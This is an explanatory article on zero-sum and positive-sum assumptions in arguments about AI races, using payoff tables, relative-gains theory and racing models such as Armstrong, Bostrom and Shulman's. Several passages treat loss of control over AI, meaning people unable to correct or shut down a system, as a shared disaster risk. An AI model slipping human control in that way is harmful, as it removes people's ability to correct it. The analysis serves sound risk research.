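# Fixed-Pie and Expanding-Pie Assumptions in Arguments about AI Risk

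## What fixed-pie and expanding-pie assumptions are

A fixed-pie assumption is the premise that the parties' choices cannot change the total available to them, so one side's gain equals the others' loss. An expanding-pie assumption is the premise that some choices raise the total, so all the parties can gain. Game theory uses the terms zero-sum and positive-sum for roughly the same contrast. Many arguments about the risks of advanced AI rest on one of these premises without stating it. Writers who think of AI as a contest with a single winner tend to favor speed and secrecy, while those who see mainly shared wealth or shared danger tend to favor agreements.

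The United States and China are building much the same technology, which can be seen as a contest one country wins or as a reason to cooperate. President Donald Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads on AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). President Xi Jinping told Trump in September 2026 that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, as Guangming Online reported in *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Within one week in November, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers, and then Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do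 with competition, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that saw the relationship as purely competitive or purely cooperative would have had little reason to do both.

A few terms recur in these debates. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialized chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them. Recent news reports may use the second term differently, because the White House says that Trump and Xi agreed to use "super intelligence" as the name for AI in general, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set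 up AI safety channel* (2026). Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

### Types of game

A payoff table lists what each player gets from every combination of choices. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show heads or tails. Alice wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. The first number in each cell is Alice's payoff.

| | Bob shows heads | Bob shows tails |
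|---|---|---|
| Alice shows heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Alice shows tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Every cell adds up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. If we subtract half a point from each player's payoff, every cell adds up to 0 and the game is zero-sum. Neither player has a reason to play differently after this change, so the two labels describe the same kind of conflict.

*"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses this game to show that whether payoffs add up to a constant depends on the scale chosen for each player. Payoffs in game theory stand for utility, a measure of how strongly a player prefers one outcome to another, and utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of Alice's payoffs by 100 doesn't change the choices she faces, but the payoffs in each cell no longer add up to the same total. On any scale, a change of outcome that helps one player hurts the other, so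 the essay proposes "completely adversarial" as a more accurate name for such games.

Positive-sum and negative-sum are looser terms, because they compare a result with some starting point. A positive-sum interaction leaves the parties with a larger total than they would otherwise have had, and a negative-sum interaction leaves them with a smaller one, as when both sides lose resources in a fight. The label can depend on the starting point. A commenter on the essay gives the example of two people who arm-wrestle for a candy bar. The match is zero-sum if they would otherwise have split the bar, positive-sum if they would have had no candy, and negative-sum if each would have had a bar of their own. Claims that an AI race "creates" or "destroys" value are similarly incomplete until the speaker names the alternative to the race.

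Most real conflicts are mixed-motive games, in which the players all want a larger total but disagree over how to divide it. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally.

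| | Vendor 2 at airport | Vendor 2 at beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Each vendor does better at the beach whatever the other does, so both go there and earn $400 in total. They could earn $680 in total if vendor 1 had the beach alone.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two mixed-motive games dominate the literature on AI races. One is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a prosecutor questions two suspects separately and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would prefer joint silence to joint confession. Silence counts as cooperating and confession as defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game as one in which T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R is the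 reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone.

An arms race can have this order. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, another LessWrong essay, gives numbers for a nuclear race in which a country loses 1 by building the weapon and can take 2 from its rival if it builds alone. If both build, each loses 1 and neither takes anything.

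| | Country 2 refrains | Country 2 builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 refrains | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Country 1 builds | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Here T is 1, R is 0, P is −1 and S is −2. Each country is better off by 1 if it builds, whether or not the other does. If both build for that reason, each gets −1, a negative-sum result.

In a stag hunt the reward for mutual cooperation is the best payoff of all: R is greater than both T and P, and both are greater than S. The name comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either of them can leave and catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these typical payoffs:

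| | Hunter 2 hunts stag | Hunter 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hunter 1 hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter should hunt stag if sure of the other's help, and hare if the other is likely to desert. The stag is worth 4 if the partner stays and nothing otherwise, while the hare is worth 3 for certain, so stag is the better bet only if the chance that the partner stays is above three in four. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, because neither hunter can do better by switching alone.

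Writers on AI disagree about which game describes the race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon titled their RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in order to dispute it, and only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. The choice of game affects what a treaty needs. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a country that was certain its rival would keep the treaty would still gain by cheating, so the treaty needs penalties. In a stag hunt, that certainty would be enough to make the country comply, but it is hard to obtain, so inspection and verification matter most.

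### Three separate questions

In debates about AI, people often conflate whether the total can grow, how the parties divide it, and what the parties care about. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

Growth can leave a party worse off. *Positive sum doesn't mean "win-win"* gives the example of a deal in which one side gains $5 and the other loses $2, for a total gain of $3. Similarly, the arrangement that earns the hot-dog vendors the most money, $680 in total, gives vendor 2 only $80, compared with $100 when both stand on the beach. Vendor 2 will therefore refuse to move to the airport without at least $20 in compensation. The $680 total makes a bargain possible, but it doesn't guarantee that vendor 1 will pay.

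The pie consists of whatever the parties care about. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, while Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Trading doesn't change the number of caps, but it makes both of them better off because they value the caps differently.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose two AI companies are considering a joint project that would earn company A $5 million and company B $3 million.

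| | Gain in money | Change in lead over the other |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | +5 | +2 |
| Company B | +3 | −2 |
| Total | +8 | 0 |

The project is positive-sum in money. If the companies care only about which of them is ahead, it is zero-sum, and company B should turn down $3 million. Changing the terms can't fix this, because any change that helps B's position hurts A's by the same amount. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) notes that any two-player game becomes zero-sum if each player's payoff is replaced with the difference between their own payoff and the other player's. A forecast that AI will greatly raise world income is therefore relevant to whether the total can grow, but not to how much governments care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival. Evidence on that has to come from how governments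 behave.

One remedy, from the discussion under *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, is to name what a situation is zero-sum in. Politics, for example, is zero-sum in seats, though some governments leave nearly everyone better off than others do. Being specific matters because calling a whole situation zero-sum suggests a strategy for it. In a two-player zero-sum game, it is rational to use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. In the stag hunt above, the same rule leads both hunters to take the hare, since its worst result is 3 and the worst result of hunting stag is 0. They then get 3 each when they could have had 4.

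### Splitting a game into common and competitive parts

Most situations mix shared and opposed interests, so it helps to measure how much of each a game contains. Kalai and Kalai show that every two-player game can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a common part, in which the players have identical interests, and a competitive part, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players' payoffs in a cell of the table are u1 and u2, the common part gives each player the average, (u1 + u2)/2. The competitive part gives player 1 half the difference, (u1 − u2)/2, and gives player 2 the same number with the opposite sign.

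The race table from above splits as follows.

| Choices | Payoffs | Common part | Competitive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only country 1 builds | 1, −2 | −0.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −1.5 |
| Only country 2 builds | −2, 1 | −0.5, −0.5 | −1.5, 1.5 |
| Both build | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

A country that builds lowers the common part of its payoff by 0.5 and raises the competitive part by 1.5, whatever its rival does. This net gain of 1 is the incentive that drives the race. If the countries cared only about the common part, neither would build. When both build, the competitive gains cancel and each country is left with the common loss of 1.

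Now suppose that building also carries a danger, such as loss of control, that lowers each country's payoff by 2 if either of them builds. The competitive column does not change, because a harm that falls equally on both cancels out of the difference. The common part falls by 2 in every row but the first. A country that builds alone now gets −1, which is worse than the 0 it gets when neither builds. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, even though the rivalry is as strong as before.

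Kalai and Kalai also use the split to calculate what each player should receive in a negotiated deal. Both players start with the highest payoff in the common part. Player 1 then adds the amount he can guarantee himself in the competitive part, and player 2 subtracts the same amount. For the vendors, the highest common payoff is $340 each and the adjustment is $100, so vendor 1 should get $440 and vendor 2 $240. To reach these amounts, vendor 1 takes the beach, earns $600 and pays vendor 2 $160.

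Kalai and Kalai point out that this solution assumes binding agreements, side payments and risk-neutral players. Rival governments rarely meet all of those conditions. The split also needs a common unit such as money, because doubling one country's payoffs on paper would change the split without changing the country's choices. For an AI race, the method is more useful for sorting the incentives than for predicting what the two sides would agree to.

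### Time horizon and the choice of parties

The label an analyst gives a contest can depend on how far ahead they look. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. In a single round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each. Unsafe play is then both the tempting choice and the better joint result, so there is no dilemma. But the risk of disaster accumulates over the whole race. Two players who always choose safety can expect 59 each, while two who never do can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual safety is better once the risk of disaster over the race exceeds 9/68, or about 13 percent.

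A longer horizon can also make cooperation easier to sustain, because players can reward or punish what others did earlier. Soon after the first prisoner's dilemma experiment, in 1950, the mathematician John Nash noted that if the game has no known last round, it can be an equilibrium for each player to cooperate until the other defects and to defect from then on. This argument depends on later rounds that matter, and a country that believes the winner of an AI race will dominate permanently will not expect such rounds.

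The verdict also depends on whom the analyst counts as a party. The two prisoners gain together when they stay silent, but the prosecutor loses two convictions. *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* notes that any two-player game can be made zero-sum by adding a third player whose payoff is the negative of the other two combined. Leaving people out can hide a loss. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI companies that decide how fast to develop their systems. Once their capabilities pass a safety threshold, they risk a disaster whose only effect in the model is to end both companies' profits permanently. Companies that are level with each other both pause if they are only a little past the threshold, and race if they are far past it. This result reflects only the companies' interests, because the people whom a real disaster would harm are not players in the game. If their losses counted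 as well, pausing would presumably be the better choice over a wider range of capabilities.

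## Relative gains: how rivalry persists while everyone gets richer

A company that cares only about its lead over a rival may turn down a joint project that would make both richer. Since the 1980s, scholars of international relations have argued about whether governments behave the same way. Realists hold that, because no authority stands above countries to enforce their promises, each must worry about what its partners will do with new wealth and power. Neoliberal institutionalists agree that no such authority exists but think countries can still cooperate for mutual benefit, often through international institutions.

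Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, made the realist case that states are "defensive positionalists", whose main aim in any relationship is to stop others from gaining on them. A state will therefore stay out of an arrangement that would bring it large benefits if it expects its partner to benefit more. In Grieco's formula, a state's payoff is its own gain minus k times the amount by which its partner's gain exceeds its own, where k measures how sensitive the state is to that gap. Grieco thought k was above zero even between allies.

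The formula allows more cooperation than the claim it was meant to express. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, gives the example of a state that would gain 25 from a deal while its partner gained 60. If k is 0.7, the state's payoff is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so it accepts the deal even though its partner gains more than twice as much. If k is 1, the payoff is −10 and it refuses. Lieshout also objects that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains much more from it.

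### A payoff for relative gains

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, replied with a formal model in which each country's payoff is its own gain minus r times its rival's gain. Ebina (2022), in *相対的利得と国際交渉のダイナミクス* ("Relative Gains and the Dynamics of International Negotiation"), explains that r can represent fear of a stronger rival or envy. Grieco's formula describes the same preferences on a different scale, with r equal to k/(1 + k), so a k of 0.7 corresponds to an r of about 0.41.

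If r is 0, a country cares only about its own gain. If r is 1, it cares only about the difference between its own gain and its rival's, which makes any two-player game zero-sum, however much wealth the game creates. In the split into common and competitive parts, r multiplies the common part by 1 − r and the competitive part by 1 + r, so the shared interest shrinks as r rises and disappears when r reaches 1.

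Even a modest r can change a game. Suppose that in a stag hunt, each country gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 1 and the defector gets 3. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a country at different values of r.

| Outcome for the country | r = 0 | r = 1/3 | r = 1/2 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 2.67 | 2 | 0 |
| It defects alone | 3 | 2.67 | 2.5 | 2 |
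| Both defect | 2 | 1.33 | 1 | 0 |
| It cooperates alone | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium as long as 4 − 4r is at least 3 − r, which holds when r is at most 1/3. When r is between 1/3 and 1, each country does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The stag hunt has then become a prisoner's dilemma, even though what the countries receive hasn't changed.

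Cooperation becomes fragile well before r reaches 1/3. When r is 0, a country should cooperate if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. That threshold rises to 75 percent when r is 0.2 and to 100 percent when r is 1/3.

In general, the threshold is (R − T)/(R − S), where R, T and S are the reward, temptation and sucker payoffs introduced earlier. If mutual cooperation paid 10 instead of 4, the threshold would rise from 1/3 to 7/9. Large joint gains can therefore outweigh quite strong rivalry. Snidal concluded that seeking relative gains matters much less when the underlying game is not already a prisoner's dilemma.

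An r near 1 also differs greatly in practice from an r of exactly 1. Ebina simulated two governments that negotiate repeatedly over a policy, each through a negotiator it chooses. With r at 0.9, they needed about ten rounds to get as close to an efficient agreement as they got in one round with r at 0. After 50 rounds, they had nearly reached an efficient agreement. With r at 1, they never moved. In the simulation, though, each round brings the governments little relative gain when r is high, so they have less reason to keep negotiating.

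### Why a government might care about its rival's gains

Putting r into a payoff doesn't explain why a government's r would be high or low. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern to the constraints countries face rather than their preferences. In Powell's model, each country wants only to do well for itself. But if a country loses little enough by using force, it can use an advantage it gains now to impose losses on its rival later.

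Suppose a deal would give country A 5 units and country B 8. A should accept if B cannot use its extra strength against A. But if B could use it next year to take 6 units from A, A would end up with a net loss of 1 and should refuse. A would be considering only its own gains and losses, though an observer might conclude that it resents B's success.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, an essay for political science students, compares this with how economists study firms. Economists assume that a monopoly and a firm with many competitors both want to maximize profit, and they explain the difference in behavior by the market. The essay argues that scholars should likewise explain a state's concern for relative gains by its security situation, rather than treat it as a fixed trait.

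A government's attitude toward a rival is not enough to predict which AI deals it will accept. A government could share AI tools for diagnosing disease with a rival but refuse to share tools for breaking into computer networks. If its own defenses improved, it could also become more willing to cooperate without becoming any friendlier.

### More than two competitors

Snidal found that relative gains matter less when there are more than two competitors. With two countries, any gain for a partner is a gain for the only rival. With more, a country that refuses a deal may fall behind others that accept similar ones.

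Suppose each of three countries cares only about its own gain minus the average gain of the other two. This is the three-country equivalent of setting r to 1. Any two of them can make a deal that gives each a gain of 4.

| Deals made | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Payoff to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B only | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| B and C only | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| All three pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

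If A and B were the only countries, a deal between them would be worth nothing to either, because both would gain 4. With C present, the deal is worth 2 to each. A would even accept 3 while B got 5, since 3 − 5/2 is still positive. Once all three pairs have made deals, nobody is ahead, but a country that pulled out of its deals would drop from 0 to −4. Countries that care only about their relative position can therefore sustain a network of cooperation.

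The payoffs in every row of the example add up to zero, so A and B gain at C's expense. If the three countries instead had a single treaty that collapsed when any one of them left, a country that left would not fall behind the others. Having more competitors therefore helps alliances and networks of separate deals more than it helps an agreement that requires every country to take part.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco, a realist, objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Snidal answered with another proof that did not depend on those assumptions. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that states compare percentage gains, and that new states now usually appear when an existing one breaks up. Under these assumptions, relative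 gains can still inhibit cooperation in many conditions as the number of states grows. Percentages matter because a deal worth 10 to each side adds 10 percent to a country that has 100, but only 1 percent to a country that has 1,000.

Analysts who describe AI as a contest between the United States and China have therefore made an assumption that favors rivalry. In a two-country model, anything China gains counts fully against the United States. If the analyst also counts other governments that could buy, build or restrict advanced AI, refusing to work with one partner can mean losing ground to several. But Snidal allows that relative gains may shape cooperation when a few states matter far more than the rest. If only two countries can build the most capable systems, the two-country model is reasonable for agreements about those systems, though it would be a poor one for agreements about selling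 or using ordinary AI products, where many more countries have something to offer.

### Goods that cannot grow for everyone

People also care about rank for reasons other than security. The economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things that people value because they are scarce. He argues in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* that no amount of economic growth can satisfy everyone's desire for social distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership. A richer country can build more houses, but no more than half of its people can have a house better than the typical one.

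*Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) argues that as societies become richer and meet their basic needs, zero-sum contests over position become more prominent and the mutual benefits of markets less so. Capitalist institutions are good at producing more goods but may not be well suited to managing scarcity of position. If AI makes countries much richer, governments could likewise have fewer disputes over basic goods and more over who leads.

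Military superiority is positional too. If two countries each double their forces, both spend money and neither gains an advantage over the other. Security is different, because two countries can both be safe from attack. A government that wants to be safe can sometimes reach an agreement that leaves its rival safe as well, but no agreement can make each country stronger than the other.

The goal of "leading in AI" combines positional benefits, such as being first and the prestige that comes with it, with benefits such as better medicine and higher productivity, which one country can have without taking them from another. A government that gives up first place is certain to lose the positional benefits, but how much else it loses depends on what the leader can do with the lead.

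### Why a long future can delay agreement

A long future makes cooperation easier to sustain, but Fearon (1998) points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that it can also make an agreement harder to reach. Before countries can enforce a deal, they have to choose one, and there are usually many that both sides would prefer to no deal. The longer the chosen deal will last, the more each side stands to gain by holding out for better terms.

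Fearon models the negotiation as a war of attrition. Two deals are available, and each country prefers a different one. While they hold out, both bear the cost of having no agreement, and the first to give in gets the less favorable deal. The average delay in the model, if the dispute does not end at once, is

(gap between the two deals) ÷ (discount rate × combined cost of waiting).

The gap is how much more a country gets each year from the deal it prefers than from the other deal. The cost of waiting is how much more it would get each year from that other deal than from no deal. The discount rate is how much less a benefit is worth for each year it is delayed. In one of Fearon's examples, the gap is 1 and the cost of waiting is 5 a year for each country. With a discount rate of 10 percent, the average delay is one year, and the chance of agreement within the first year is about 63 percent.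 With a rate of 2 percent, the same formula gives an average delay of five years and an 18 percent chance of agreement within the first year.

A larger total does not necessarily make agreement harder. If every payoff in the example doubled, the loss from waiting would also double and the delay would stay the same. Larger joint gains make agreement harder when they come from a longer-lasting deal, or when they widen the gap between the possible deals more than they raise the loss from waiting. The result also depends on how countries negotiate. Fearon notes that when many compromises are possible, bargaining theory allows for both quick agreement and long delay.

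The early Cold War offers some support. Many scholars describe the US-Soviet arms race as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but both governments expected to face each other for decades, which should have helped them cooperate. Cooperation was difficult partly because the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory, which made compliance hard to check. But Fearon argues that the Eisenhower administration was also holding out for better terms. In 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. By the time of the SALT I arms talks, satellites had made it possible to verify limits on missiles, and the main obstacles were disagreements over which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

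An AI agreement that fixed each country's share of computing power for decades would invite the same kind of bargaining. A one-year agreement to share safety test results would probably be easier to conclude, because neither side would lose much by accepting imperfect terms. But a short agreement also deters cheating less, because each side has less future cooperation to lose. Adding more parties could discourage countries from holding out, since the others might make a deal without them.

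### When relative gains should count

Countries can bargain hard over shares without fearing each other's gains. Fearon reserves the term "relative-gains problem" for cases in which a country rejects every division of the benefits because it expects its partner to use the resulting strength against it. By this standard, he finds little support for Grieco's account in the trade disputes realists have studied. American, European and Japanese negotiators fought for larger shares, but there is little evidence that they feared their partners' gains would lead to military threats or economic extortion.

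A government deciding whether to accept a deal can therefore ask whether its rival could use the advantage to coerce it, how soon, and how much the rival would lose by doing so. In the earlier example, B could use its advantage to take 6 from A. If B would lose 7 through fighting or reduced trade, the threat is weak and A should take its gain of 5. If B would need ten years to build enough strength, A has time to collect the benefits and restore the balance.

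*The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) shows that large, rapid changes in relative power can prevent an efficient settlement even when both sides know everything about each other's position, because the side about to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength. The usual remedy is to punish a partner who cheats, but the weaker side may no longer be able to do so. The extreme case would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give one side lasting dominance over all rivals.

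The benefits of AI differ widely in how easily a rival could turn them into a threat. A rival's profits from an AI tutor for schoolchildren could pay for weapons, but only slowly and through a budget that other countries can watch. A rival's lead in finding flaws in foreign computer networks could be used within days and at little cost. A government that gave up trade in products like the tutor to protect itself from cyberattacks would lose the benefits of that trade without becoming much safer.

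Even when an advantage is convertible, the parties may still be able to reach a deal by changing how the gains are divided. If B paid A 1.5 out of its gain of 8, each would have 6.5 and neither would have gained on the other. Such payments work well when the gain is money, but less well when it is a military capability that its owner would not give up at any price the other side could pay.

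## The argument for racing and the value placed on a rival's success

People who want their country or company to race toward advanced AI usually think a rival's lead would be an advantage that no payment could make up for. Their argument has four premises:

1. Rivals will build advanced AI even if the country or company holds back.
2. A rival's success would be nearly as bad as a disaster.
3. Whoever builds it first gains a decisive and lasting lead.
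4. Moving faster adds less risk than losing the race would.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes a passage in which he calls hopes for an international safety treaty fanciful. He argues that if the American and Chinese governments took AI seriously enough to worry about safety, they would also see that economic and military predominance was at stake. He writes that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind." Each side would then have a strong incentive to abandon the treaty and rush ahead, which he calls "breakout".

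Governments have reasoned similarly. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because it believed the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026 and said that winning would itself help address the risks of AI.

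Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of the argument but not its conclusion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposes that developers slow down so that safety work can keep up. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that Amodei would limit the slowdown in democracies to the size of the American lead over China.

The claim that rivals will build anyway is a prediction about their behavior, and it could be true whether or not the total gains from AI are fixed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, so restraint by one country would not end the work. But only a few developers can train the most capable systems, and how fast they move may depend on what their competitors do.

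The argument for racing assumes a fixed pie in two of its claims. One is that a decisive lead gives the winner everything, so there is a single prize. The other is that a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, which implies that none of the benefits of that success would reach anyone else. Either claim can be true without the other, since a country could win complete dominance and govern generously, or gain a modest lead and use it cruelly.

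The claim that speed adds less risk than losing depends on how bad losing would be. Suppose a country has an even chance of winning and, if it wins, a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Racing would raise its chance of winning to 70 percent but lower its chance of avoiding disaster to 80 percent. Its rival would avoid disaster 90 percent of the time in either case. If the country's own safe success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 and the rival's safe success is worth v, the country can expect

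- 0.45 + 0.45v if it is careful
- 0.56 + 0.27v if it races.

Racing is better for a side only if v, the value it places on its rival's success, is below about 0.61. If the rival then speeds up by the same amount, each side again has an even chance of winning and gets 0.40 + 0.40v, less than if both had been careful.

### A model of enmity

The best-known model of this trade-off is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

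Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by choosing a lower safety level.

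Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same s in equilibrium. To find it, consider a team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, rather than letting another team win, is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. The expected gain is therefore εse/µ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

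The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en) if µ is less than en. Otherwise teams take full precautions and the risk is zero.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ by winning, compared with s(1 − e) by losing. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose that level without being overtaken, or full safety if Δ is at least e, but it takes almost no precautions when it is barely ahead.

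The table gives the risk of disaster for two teams when µ is 1. The right-hand column gives the average risk over all possible gaps between the teams.

| Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 56% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, enmity (e) creates no risk as long as it is no higher than µ/n, where n is the number of teams, because every team then takes full precautions. With µ equal to 1, the limit is 0.5 for two teams and 0.2 for five. When capabilities are public, any enmity creates some risk, because the teams may turn out to be almost equally capable.

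In 2013 Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI researchers effectively did not know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now know more about how their capabilities compare. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites estimates that the best American systems are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. The public column is therefore probably the better guide to the present race.

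The value of µ matters as much as enmity does. At an enmity of 1, raising µ from 1 to 10 lowers the risk with public information from 67 percent to 10 percent. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by only 1 or 2 percent, while America has a tenfold advantage in compute. If so, µ is high and cutting corners gains little. But the estimate covers only the measures that safety advocates are requesting, and making a superintelligent system safe could take much more time.

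### Why even maximum enmity is not zero-sum

At an enmity of 1, a team that succeeds safely gets a payoff of 1 and its rival gets 0, so one team's success is entirely the other's loss. But a disaster gives both teams 0. If both take full precautions, each can expect 0.5. If neither knows its own or its rival's capability, the equilibrium level of precaution, s, is 0.5 and each can expect 0.25. Both teams would therefore gain from an enforceable agreement to be careful, even though neither would get anything from the other's success.

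The game becomes zero-sum only when enmity, e, is 2. A rival's safe success is then worth −1, a disaster 0, and one's own success 1. Armstrong and his co-authors mention enmity above 1, which means preferring a disaster to a rival's success, but leave it out of the model.

Some descriptions of the race imply values in that range. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), countries that see the loss from coming second as infinite rationally remove their safeguards to go faster. The formula µ/(en) gives the same result, since safety approaches zero as e grows without limit. A government official who says that the country must win whatever the consequences is therefore claiming much more than that the rival is dangerous.

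### What later models change

In the 2013 model, teams choose their precautions once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Each state loses 1 unit of utility in a disaster and e units if it loses to a safe rival, where e is always below 1. Higher enmity, meaning a larger e, sometimes has no effect in this model, but it never makes the race safer.

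Being behind can make a state more reckless. If enmity is high and the weaker state still has a fair chance of winning with inferior technology, it gambles on deploying early. It would be more careful if it caught up, because it could then deploy an equally powerful version with less risk. If it is so far behind that gambling would rarely work, or if it doesn't much mind losing, it waits. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, described earlier, found similar behaviour in human players, who made less safe choices when they fell behind.

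This result complicates the case for a large American lead. Anthropic argues that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing, and it wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A lead would reduce that pressure if China became unable to compete or didn't see American success as a catastrophe. But if China were behind, still able to compete, and expecting permanent subordination, it would have more reason to take risks. A moderate lead therefore becomes more dangerous as the rivalry gets closer to the one that advocates of racing describe.

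Safety research can also backfire when enmity is low. In one example from Stafford and his co-authors, where enmity (e) is 0.3, the weaker state can hold back if deploying the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 17 percent. If researchers bring the risk just below 17 percent, both states deploy that version at every stage, and the overall chance of disaster rises. Larger safety improvements would eventually lower the overall chance again. At high enmity, states are more likely to be deploying their most powerful systems already, so making those systems safer is more likely to help.

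*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) relaxes the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. It adds a parameter m for the race's decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in score raises a team's chance of winning, not how much the winner gains. With two teams, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader a 62 percent chance of winning if m is 5 and an 88 percent chance if m is 20. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which m is infinite and any lead guarantees victory.

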